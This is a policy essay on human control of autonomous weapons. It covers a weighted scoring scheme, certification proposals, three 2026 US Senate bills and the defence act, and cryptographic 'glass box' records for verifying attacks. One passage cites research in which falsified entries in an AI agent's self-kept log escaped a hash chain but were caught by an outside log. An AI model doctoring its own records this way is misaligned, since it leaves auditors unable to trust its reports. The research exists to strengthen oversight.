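| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | Logs that a body outside the unit can review |

A system that scores zero for time and full marks for everything else gets a total of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. The operator has a stop button that always works, but by the time a hospital's records start to disappear from the screen, they are already gone, so the button can only prevent the next attack. If the paper had given time a weight of 0.30 and override 0.10, the same system would have scored 0.70.

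Whether 0.90 is enough depends on the target. The pass mark is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets R at 15, which no court has adopted. When π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875, so the system that gives the reviewer no time to intervene passes. When π is 1, meaning the target is certain to be civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98 and the system fails.

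An attacker who thinks a target is 85 percent likely to be civilian should ordinarily treat it as civilian and leave it alone, however good the controls on the weapon are. The formula instead requires a higher score, which a sufficiently well-run system could meet.

The total sets no minimum score for any dimension. The paper acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a system that scores only 0.60 on override but 0.88 overall. It therefore requires a separate check that each dimension reaches a reference level, which for the 0.875 pass mark is about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for the rest. The system with no time to intervene would fail this check. But the requirement is in a footnote, and the paper's proposed treaty language mentions only the total. Under that language, a state could escape responsibility for harm if the total exceeded the pass mark and the harm came from an action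 outside the system's programmed limits, even if the system failed the separate check.

The paper also says that no dimension "can be traded away for a higher total". This is true only in the sense that lowering one score never raises the total by itself. A developer could cut the time score by 0.30, which lowers the total by 0.03, and raise the override score by 0.15, which raises it by 0.045. The total would go up even though people had less time to act.

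A minimum on every dimension would prevent such trades. Under Sharkey's guidelines, for example, an attack must meet every condition on the list. But a strict minimum can fail a system for a weakness that hardly matters in its use. Software that defends a network may have to block an intrusion in milliseconds, and the crew operating a ship's missile defence has only seconds to act. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that many defensive cyber systems would, by design, score badly on override.

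The minimum time for intervention could be lower for defence, as long as the government published it. The government would then have to say openly that it accepts almost no time for intervention in a certain kind of system, and explain what makes up for this. In a weighted total, the same decision would barely change the score and would be easy to miss. Governments could still use a total to compare systems that meet all the minimums.

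Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The totals ran from 0.19 to 0.66. Every operation fell below the reference level on all five dimensions, so their failure doesn't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. The only system to pass was a hypothetical defensive one, which the researchers scored at 0.91. When three instances of a large language model applied the same criteria, all three scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. The researchers accept this as a weakness. The instances agreed closely, but copies of one model may share mistakes, and the panel of human experts that the researchers call for has not yet met.

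Even a perfect score would describe only the conditions for control, not whether the operator exercises it. None of the five dimensions covers whether the operator looks at the screen. Finding that out would require a seeded test, and examiners could use the score to decide what to test, such as whether an operator with an hour to intervene does so.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would shift effort away from human control during an attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings calls meaningful human control "ill-defined" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, objective and rigorous tests would have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people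 could in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would share the burden of proof and lose the US indemnity that protects them when their weapons cause battlefield accidents.

The proposal is based on how badly people can perform in combat. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation identified 130 human errors behind the attack. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Cummings argues that if a weapon could be shown to make fewer such mistakes than people, commanders would be obligated to use it. This argument is strong for anyone who values human control mainly because it protects civilians.

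Dissatisfaction with the phrase "meaningful human control" goes beyond supporters of autonomous weapons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that raises concerns about such weapons argues that the UN talks have achieved so little in large part because states rely on the phrase to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Even *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), which calls for meaningful human control over all AI systems, acknowledges that the concept has no universally accepted definition.

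In 2019, Cummings thought that only weapons like the Tomahawk, which are aimed at fixed, well-mapped targets, met the standard. Image-recognition software still made gross mistakes when shown a bus or a fire engine from an unusual angle. It has improved a great deal since. The harder obstacle, which Cummings also acknowledged, is that engineers don't know how to test these systems for mistakes in conditions nobody foresaw. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2025 review, still treats how to certify better-than-human performance as an unresolved problem.

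Certification also runs into the problem of the 81 combinations. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Repeating this for every combination would take 24,300 tests. A computer can run that many simulations far more easily than an army can find that many real cases, which is an advantage over testing people. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated streets are, and the certificate would cover only the conditions that the testers included. It would need to restrict where and how commanders may use the weapon. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, regards similar restrictions as a form of control.

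To show that a weapon is better than a human, testers also need to know how well humans do. They would have to give trained crews the same cases as the weapon, including some with known errors, and count how many of those errors the crews caught. Certifying the weapon therefore still requires the human measurements that certification seems to replace.

Certifying weapons also would not remove the need to check the people who choose targets. Cummings's other main example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. Intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers did not notice the error. A certified guided bomb would have hit the embassy just as accurately. The same would be true of the school in Minab if the missile hit the coordinates officers had given it. Cummings says accountability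 at this level is "quite clear", but the months of delay and secrecy after Minab suggest otherwise.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* disputes the broader argument that human judgment during development and testing is enough. It argues that if the intentions of developers and commanders can't meaningfully explain a particular outcome, their judgment isn't doing what supporters of the argument wanted it to do. Suppose tests show that a weapon is wrong in one attack out of 100 and soldiers are wrong in five, and the weapon then destroys an ambulance. The test results explain why the commander chose the weapon, but not why it attacked the ambulance, and perhaps nobody can explain that.

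How much this matters depends on what human control is for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, distinguishes five purposes, including safety, dignity and responsibility, and argues that each calls for different institutions. Certification could do a lot for safety, because four fewer mistakes in every 100 attacks would save lives even if no one could explain the one remaining mistake. It could partly serve responsibility if a named official signed the certificate and the manufacturer could no longer rely on its indemnity. It doesn't address the objection that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

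## The United States bills of 2026

Cummings wanted a senior person to answer for a weapon before anyone used it. In mid-2026 several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, proposed laws that would impose duties of this kind.

Three Senate bills contain general rules on human involvement:

- The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), or Coons-Reed for short, comes from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, senior Democrats on defence matters.
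- The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), known as the HALO Act, comes from Adam Schiff of California.
- The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) comes from Mark Kelly of Arizona, who worked on it with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

The bills' best chance of becoming law was through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Coons-Reed and Kelly's bill into its draft of the act.

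### Levels of judgment that measure risk

Coons-Reed would require the secretary of defense to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase Directive 3000.09 has left undefined since 2012. The bill appears to define the phrase by sorting autonomous weapons into two levels. If they fail to act as designed, Level 1 weapons pose "little to no risk to human life or safety", and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk.

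The bill's "levels of human judgment" are actually levels of risk. A commander who knows that a drone is Level 2 knows that a malfunction could kill people, but not whether someone must examine each target, watch the drone, or only approve the mission. Nothing else in the bill specifies this, because none of its duties for weapons depends on the level.

The levels are also coarse. Most weapons with a warhead would be Level 2, whether they target radars in a desert or people in a city. The levels reflect only the risk of malfunction, so they don't account for a weapon that works as designed but destroys the wrong building because its target file is out of date.

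The bill sorts AI software into two separate levels. A program is Level 2 if it uses data protected by privacy or health-records law, or if its failure would "severely affect" the department's ability to carry out the program's mission. Neither test mentions civilian deaths. Software that schedules medical appointments would automatically be Level 2 because of the data it uses, and would need a privacy assessment, while software that ranks bombing targets would be Level 2 only if its failure severely affected the mission. Officials could reasonably decide that bombing a school is such a failure, but the bill leaves that decision to them.

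The bill's strongest-looking provision forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This rules out only inappropriate levels of judgment, and the bill's definition doesn't help, because inserting it produces a ban on using force without "moderate to high risk", which makes no sense. An officer accused of breaking the rule could answer, as under the directive, that the level of judgment suited the circumstances. The same list bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, which is much easier to apply because it specifies the decision a machine may not make.

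Two other duties are more concrete. Personnel must "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and operators must keep a way to deactivate a weapon that behaves illegally or unexpectedly. An investigator could check whether a unit assigned anyone to watch a drone and whether the stop command worked. The drafters could make the levels similarly useful by attaching a duty to each, such as requiring a person to examine every target of a Level 2 weapon unless the department has published an exception.

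### How Coons-Reed approves a weapon

The Coons-Reed bill keeps the directive's two reviews, one before prototyping or formal development and one before fielding, and takes most of its checklists from the directive. The main change is who decides. The directive requires three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, to agree at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering decides, and has to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before fielding. This makes it clear who is to blame for a bad approval and would probably speed up decisions. But that official's main job is to develop new technology, and the policy office would lose its power to block a weapon.

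Approvals under the bill last three years, whereas the directive's approvals have no expiry date. This is an improvement, particularly because the bill also covers weapons that the department approved or exempted under the old process. A weapon exempted from review ten years ago would have to be reviewed unless it fits one of the bill's own exceptions.

However, the bill also counts any "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, without defining the term or saying who decides. If engineers update a drone's recognition software every month, they will produce 36 versions before the approval expires. Each may closely resemble the one before, while the last differs greatly from the first. A strict reading of the text would prevent this drift by requiring a comparison with the version officials reviewed, but the bill doesn't require anyone to write the comparison down.

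The bill's waiver is narrower than the directive's in one respect, because it covers only the updated legal review required before fielding, not the senior approval. The under secretary may "temporarily" waive that review "for longer than one year" if the weapon is going to a real conflict or there is a compelling national interest. This sets a minimum length for the waiver where one would expect a maximum, and may be a mistake for "no longer than one year". As the bill is written, a weapon could be used throughout a war without the updated review.

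The bill lists ten exceptions. Several are uncontroversial, such as those for unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. Another, similar to one in the directive, covers operator-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks, which would include Patriot. This exception removes the duties on judgment and monitoring, along with both reviews. It appears to remove the testing requirements too, because they apply only to systems covered by the bill's general policy, and excepted systems are not. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment still applies. Testing exposed Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles, so it is a poor requirement to drop for missile defence, even if there are good reasons to let such systems fire quickly.

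The last exception covers any weapon that no human continuously monitors, if it has been reviewed and the secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, and the exception takes effect if none of them objects within 30 days. This resembles Cummings's proposal, and the secretary would also have to measure how well the supervised alternatives perform. The committees' power to object may also be weak. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law, so a president could dispute a single committee's veto.

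An excepted weapon would still have to incorporate appropriate human judgment before killing anyone. Because nobody would be monitoring the weapon, the department would have to argue that the judgment took place earlier, when the secretary compared the weapon with the alternatives or a commander launched it. Coons-Reed therefore seems to allow human judgment to count as "appropriate" even when nobody supervises the weapon.

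### The HALO Act's designated commander

Schiff's bill requires the secretary to ensure that, for "each engagement or class of engagements" with a covered weapon, a designated commander is identified as accountable under military and international law, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. That commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

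With a designated commander, investigators would know from the start whose decision to examine. Scapegoating would also be less likely. Elish worried that blame falls on the operator nearest the machine, but the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon.

That definition may cover commanders too senior to judge each engagement. In the Iran war it could have meant Admiral Cooper, whose forces hit more than 13,000 targets. If a tenth of those strikes had involved covered weapons, Cooper would have been answerable for 1,300 engagements and could not have studied each of them. The phrase "class of engagements" allows for this problem but doesn't limit how broad a class can be. "All strikes on missile launchers this month" might be one, in which case the commander would exercise ultimate judgment once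 and the weapons would attack for weeks. The bill also creates no new offence, so a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander intended, which the commander's name on a form doesn't show.

Weapons must have limits on their targets, area and duration, and may not expand them without explicit human authorisation. The designated commander must independently review any material expansion. Such a rule is one of the easier ones to check, since a log can show when the limits changed and who changed them. The UN expert group dropped a similar rule in September 2026.

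The department must keep records of target-selection data, the system's decision logic and human operators' actions, including the commander's, in enough detail for someone to review compliance after the engagement. These records would cover most of an engagement record, and might have settled whether anyone ordered the launch that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. The bill requires "secure logging" but does not specify how to prevent officers from altering the records, how long to keep them or who must read them. It gives the right to audit the technology and its data to the department's own cleared personnel.

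Senior review works much as it does under the directive, with three officials at each stage. A variant needs new reviews before development and before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ materially from those already approved. Unlike "substantially similar", this test gives reviewers a list of things to compare, but they could still disagree about which differences are material.

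Several exemptions also depend on circumstances that an outsider could check. Supervised missile defences are normally exempt from advance review unless their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. In that case, officials must certify that the system can distinguish military targets from civilians in crowded surroundings. A broader exemption covers defences that have no time for individual approval, but only if death or serious injury isn't a reasonably foreseeable result. Patriot might not have qualified in 2003, because tests had already shown the danger to friendly aircraft. Unlike the exceptions in Coons-Reed, those in the HALO Act leave the testing requirements in force.

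The bill comes close to requiring a test that would show whether a human reviewer helps. Evaluators "may" examine how operators respond, to ensure that the operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. A stronger version would replace "may" with "must" and require evaluators to report how many wrong recommendations the operators rejected.

This bill has the toughest enforcement provisions of the three. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered system already in use. If the secretary could not attest that a system complied with certain sections, the department would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. But the same paragraph calls for any justification for continuing to use the system while the department fixes the problem, and a separate report would cover reasons for keeping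 non-compliant systems in service. The department's lawyers would surely argue that Congress would not have requested those reasons if it meant to forbid continued use.

### Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility"

Kelly's bill tries to define the human role directly. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". This means the person must be able to understand the weapon's operational context; supervise, intervene in or end the use of force; and ensure that it complies with the law.

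This is more informative than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it lists things a designer can provide and a tester can look for. But it shares the directive's weakness of covering what operators are able to do rather than what they do.

The definition also qualifies the ability to supervise and intervene, which guarantees human responsibility, with the words "when appropriate given system design". The bill repeats those words in its separate requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control. A designer who builds a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision isn't appropriate given the design. The requirements could then depend on the design choices they should constrain. All the design requirements, including those on records, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

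The bill's testing requirements are firmer. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's testing office, would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before it enters service. The director would have to confirm that the weapon allows ultimate human responsibility and has passed reliability tests. It would have to be retested after any significant software update or change in environment, and an independent team would have to try to deceive or disrupt it. Within 18 months of enactment, the office would have to publish testing standards that include benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Outsiders might eventually be able to compare a unit's performance with those benchmarks.

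Some of the bill's provisions seem to respond to the Patriot inquiries. Operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets manually and would have to retrain when the software changes. They could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The bill would also create a Pentagon office to reduce civilian harm, after Hegseth cut the existing centre that worked on the no-strike list.

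### A desert weapon retrained for towns

Suppose the Army has approval for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its software recognises a target and then dives on it. The drone attacks armoured vehicles in open desert, and nobody examines the target first. A year later, engineers retrain the software on pictures of streets so that soldiers can use the drone in towns.

The change matters even if the software recognises vehicles as well over the town as over the desert. Suppose tests in both places show that it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one, and that each flight passes one real target. A desert flight also passes 20 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of false matches is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02. A flight over the town passes 2,000, so the expected number is two. If the weapon meets the vehicles in random order and always recognises the real target,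 it will hit a civilian vehicle first on about 1 percent of desert flights and 57 percent of flights over the town.

Under Coons-Reed, officials might have placed the munition in Level 1 for use in an empty desert. They would have to move it to Level 2 for use in a town, but the move itself would not require any further action. Whether the munition needs a new senior review depends on whether the town version is a substantially similar variant. The Army could argue that it is, because the airframe, the warhead and most of the code are unchanged. A critic could answer that the new version is meant for streets, not open desert. If the Army prevailed, the desert approval would cover the town version for two more years. The testing office would still have to ensure that the changes were appropriately tested, which might reveal the problem, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary to act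 on the results during those two years. The existing directive would require both reviews again if the change went beyond what the officials had approved, so Coons-Reed could be weaker on this point than the policy it is meant to strengthen.

The HALO Act is clearer. Because the algorithms and the environment have both changed materially, the munition would need a new review before development and another before fielding, including tests with a realistic civilian presence. Each flight over the town, or each class of flights, would have an accountable commander. If the munition lost its radio link, it could attack only targets that an operator had selected beforehand. But the text seems to let the operator select a whole type of target in advance, such as "armoured vehicles". On that reading, the munition could still attack when an enemy jammed it, and the rule would not prevent the mistakes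 in the example.

Kelly's bill calls for retesting both because the software has changed and because the environment has. It is less clear whether a munition already in service would need a new certificate. The certification rule also applies only to weapons that can operate without human supervision, so a town version that worked only while an operator watched might need no certificate, even if the operator had two seconds to stop each dive.

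| | Coons-Reed | HALO Act | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New senior review | Only if the town version is not "substantially similar" | Yes, at two stages | No, but the testing office certifies weapons that can operate unsupervised |
| New tests | Yes, as the testing office directs | Yes, with a realistic civilian presence | Yes, if it can operate unsupervised |
| Named person accountable for the attack | No | Yes | No |
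| Record of what the operator did | No | Yes | Yes, as far as practicable |
| Person must examine each vehicle | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A general law probably shouldn't decide for every weapon whether an operator has to look at the target, since the same rule would be useless for missile defence. But none of the bills requires the officials who approve the town version to record whether an operator has to look at the vehicle, so the gap in the directive would remain.

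### Software that recommends targets

The strike on the school in Minab involved a missile and possibly targeting software, but apparently no autonomous weapon. The bills differ on whether they would cover such software.

The HALO Act covers weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. That wording alone seems broad enough to include the Maven Smart System, but the Act exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. A system like Lavender, which reportedly supplied names for officers to approve, would be exempt. A lawyer might argue that the second exemption does not apply because the outcome of identifying a target is a strike, but the first probably still would.

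Coons-Reed requires "artificial intelligence capabilities" to go through the same two reviews as weapons, but it exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If that exemption covers targeting software, it removes much of what another subsection requires. A court would probably look for a reading that avoids this conflict, but Congress could resolve it by revising the text.

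Kelly's requirements on design, records and incident reports apply to any AI capability the department develops, acquires or operates. The bill never defines "AI capability", which taken literally includes payroll software as well as Maven. The bill is still the most useful of the three for an investigator looking into Minab. A commander's decision to bypass an alert about old intelligence is a human action in the selection of a target, so the department would have to keep a record of it as far as practicable.

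One House proposal deals with decision-support systems directly. This makes sense because the rules can then fit the ways these systems fail. A stop button matters for a drone in flight but is nearly irrelevant to a target list, where the useful requirements cover how old the data is, which warnings the reviewer saw and who overrode them.

### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows Coons-Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill, and that the Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's contribution as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force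 as military AI spreads.

The draft combines the two vocabularies. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". People must also be able to supervise a system, and to intervene and take manual control if something fails, and the system must give its controllers adequate data. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. If the committee kept the Coons-Reed clause on similar variants, the Army could still argue that the loitering munition needed no new review before being used in towns.

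According to the association, systems would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic. Kelly's own bill also requires records of human operators' actions. Without those, a reviewer could learn why the software recommended a building but not whether anyone opened the file before approving the strike.

The HALO Act and Kelly's bill would create a central incident repository, but Coons-Reed would not. The committee adopted one for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version is the most detailed. It covers failures in the interaction between people and machines, and cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. It would follow aviation safety reporting as far as practicable, and the defence committees would get a classified briefing twice a year.

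Reports of near misses are valuable because near misses are more common than disasters. With a working repository, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned of the false missile tracks reportedly seen in Jordan. Kelly's bill also requires the department to analyse the reports and pass on appropriate findings. The analyst's unread finding about the school in Minab suggests that this matters as much as collecting the reports.

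The repository will be less useful for measuring how well human review works. If it holds 40 reports of operators catching a wrong target, readers can't judge that result without knowing how many wrong targets operators missed. A unit may file many reports because it is careless or because it is honest about its mistakes. People are also more willing to admit mistakes when they won't be punished for doing so, so a repository built for learning can't easily also provide evidence for discipline. That is a good reason to keep it separate from the engagement record, which an investigator should be able to demand even if nobody reported a problem.

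The committee's draft would require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and are robust enough to minimize failures. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The effect of such a cut depends on which bill's model Congress chooses. Under Kelly's bill, an uncertified weapon cannot enter service, so an office with a third of its money would have to delay weapons or certify them after less testing. The delays would at least be visible, and the services would have a reason to ask Congress for more testers. Under Coons-Reed, the director has many duties but the under secretary approves the weapon, so testing could shrink without delaying any weapons, and therefore without anyone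 outside noticing. Kelly's approach would also give testers some of the leverage that Patriot's evaluator lacked.

### Is a vague statute better than a vague directive?

Supporters have a good argument for a statute even if its wording stays loose. The secretary of defense can now rewrite the directive, but Congress would have to vote to abolish reviews required by law. A statute would also give legislators a firmer basis for demanding records. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues in general terms that the 2027 defence act should protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations as the department develops military AI.

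Republican support for the committee's language suggests that reviews and records need not be a partisan issue. Language in favour of autonomy may have been included to win that support, since the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. A law that regulates weapons that target people could make it harder for campaigners to get them banned later.

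There is also a military objection, which is that software changes faster than laws do, and an enemy could act while three officials are still reviewing an update. This objection is especially serious for the HALO Act, which requires two senior reviews of each material change, plus quarterly cyber tests and quarterly reviews of training. If engineers materially changed 20 weapons four times a year each, the officials would face 160 reviews annually. They would soon be approving changes based on summaries, which is the kind of reflexive approval the bill is meant to prevent. It would be better to send most updates to the testing office and reserve senior review for new environments and new kinds of target.

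The objection has little force against keeping records. A log doesn't delay an attack, and the department will want much of the same data to improve its software.

More worryingly, Congress could make the standard harder to improve. A future secretary could still define "appropriate levels of human judgment" well, but if the two levels in Coons-Reed became law, the phrase would have a statutory definition that measures something other than human judgment. The department could then claim to have met the standard by assigning each weapon a number. Congress would do better to leave the phrase undefined and require the officials who approve a weapon to write down what its operators must do.

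None of the three bills contains a criminal penalty or lets victims sue. Enforcement would depend mainly on reports to congressional committees, whose main leverage is funding. Coons-Reed would require one report a year, until 2037, on the "administration" of its rules, a term so broad that the report could cover almost anything. The HALO Act would require a list every six months of the systems the department can't certify as compliant and the requirement each one fails. Legislators could use that list to refuse funding for a particular weapon.

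### The defence act in December

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft of the defence act, which included AI provisions, by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, and Cooper and Burke (2026) compared that bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

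Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle on a single text in December, but in 2026 they failed to do so on schedule. On December 8 the House and Senate could not agree on a compromise, and each introduced a different version, according to *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, on autonomous defences against small drones, and on the autonomy of uncrewed ships.

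As of December 9 there was no compromise act, so the Senate committee's rules on records, the incident repository and the duty of ultimate human responsibility were still proposals. The Pentagon remained bound by its own directive. Committee approval did not guarantee that the rules would become law. Republicans in both chambers had voted earlier in the year to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, and both December versions left that out.

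## Tamper-evident records of each attack

The HALO Act would require "secure logging" of attacks but doesn't specify how to stop officers from rewriting the log afterwards. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already proposed a way to detect such rewriting. A state would keep the full record of each attack and give an outside body only a short code, which that body could later use to check whether anyone has changed the record.

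The method was designed for a treaty with a fixed rule that a person must select every target and decide to attack it, apart from narrow exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles. It could also serve a flexible standard, but each record would need to include more information.

### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Inspectors can't tell from the hardware whether a person or the software picks the targets, as with Anduril's Altius drone. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners read the software, and even well-documented code is hard to interpret, as Gubrud (2014) notes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* Even if inspectors could read the code, Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the state could load a different version soon after they left.

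Gubrud and Altmann therefore gave up on proving in advance that a weapon can't attack by itself. Inspectors would check afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. The method, including details that Altmann added in 2024, works like this:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with an organisation that the treaty sets up. It installs a recorder called a "glass box" on each operator's console and another on each weapon. Unlike a black box, its hardware and software are public, so everyone knows what it does.
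2. During an attack, the console saves the video and data the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The saved period runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack.
3. A computer runs this file through a cryptographic hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The console's glass box stores the hash with the time of the command.
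4. The console sends the hash and the time to the weapon's glass box, which also stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The command must come before the shot. If the console's hash is on the weapon, the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits, or the state transmits them over a secure channel. The files themselves stay with the state.
6. Months later, when the file no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for it. It picks some attacks at random and others because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human.
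7. The state hands over the file, and the inspectors run it through the same function. If the new hash matches the old one, they can trust that the file has not changed, and they examine what the operator saw and did.

Suppose a drone fires at 14:02:11 and its operator gives the command at 14:02:13, two seconds too late to have caused the shot. An officer later changes the command time in the file to 14:02:09. Even a toy hash function, which divides the time written as a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, can reveal the change. The original time, 140213, leaves 48, which the console stored as the hash that day. The altered time, 140209, leaves 44, so the inspectors know that someone has changed the file.

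The officer could have escaped detection by changing the time to 14:01:16, because 140116 also leaves a remainder of 48. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same output. Gubrud and Altmann's design adds another obstacle, because the glass box also stores the command time separately.

### What a matching hash leaves open

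A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the console hashed. The hash will still match if an entry was false from the start. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. One soldier could use another's identity code, or a program could send the command while somebody sits at the console just to be filmed.

Lodging the hash quickly gives a forger seconds to work instead of months. But if the hashes stay in the glass box until the next inspection, the state has unsupervised access to the box until then. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the owner of a warhead has a strong incentive to cheat the measurement, and proving that nobody has tampered with the equipment remains an open problem.

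*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes that compulsory self-reports can help even when states lie in them. A state that files a false account of an attack commits itself to times, places and names that a witness or a satellite image may later contradict.

Unrecorded attacks are a harder problem because they leave no hash to compare. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if the audited party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record, no sound method can conclude that it always complied. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

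The weapon's glass box isn't independent in this sense, because the same state operates the weapon and the console. Neither box would record an unregistered drone. A state also couldn't use hashes to prove that it did not carry out a strike. For example, Central Command denies responsibility for the strike on Lamerd, but there would be no hash if it was telling the truth or if it had failed to log the missile.

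The independent evidence has to come from the attack site. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes that investigators examine wreckage, reaction times and the size of drone swarms. If a recovered drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A chip designed for AI is weaker evidence, because a drone can use one to steer towards a target that a person chose. Sophisticated drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

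In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia chip in the wreckage and concluded that onboard software had selected the target, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Rosenquist's *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (2026). By Kallenborn's reasoning, the chip alone could not establish that software had made the selection.

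Wreckage and hashes would work better together. The wreckage proves that an attack took place, so the treaty organisation can ask for the matching file, and a state without one would have to explain why it is missing.

A tamper-evident record of an attack can't show whether the operator thought about it, since even video of their hands on the control stick doesn't show whether they were paying attention. The record can still show that some checks didn't happen. If the operator never opened the second satellite image, for example, they can't have compared it with the first. To find out whether operators are paying attention, an army needs to give them tests containing deliberate errors and see whether they catch them.

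A more basic weakness is that the record starts just before the operator selects the target, when other people may already have made the important mistakes. If officers had recorded the missile launch at Minab this way, the record could have shown a valid identity code, a human command and a matching hash, but it would not have shown the analyst's forgotten note or who bypassed the alerts. It would also have contained the most evidence about the person who sent the command, which is how an operator can end up taking the blame for other people's mistakes, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone". The engagement record therefore has to include the target file, its earlier versions and the decisions of the people who approved it.

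### Lost links, secrecy and the right to ask

If jamming cuts the link just after the operator's command, the console's hash never reaches the weapon, and a lawful attack looks like an autonomous one. The weapon could wait for the hash before firing, but then an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the link. A treaty might instead let the weapon continue its attack on a target the operator had already selected, as long as it stored the selection before losing contact.

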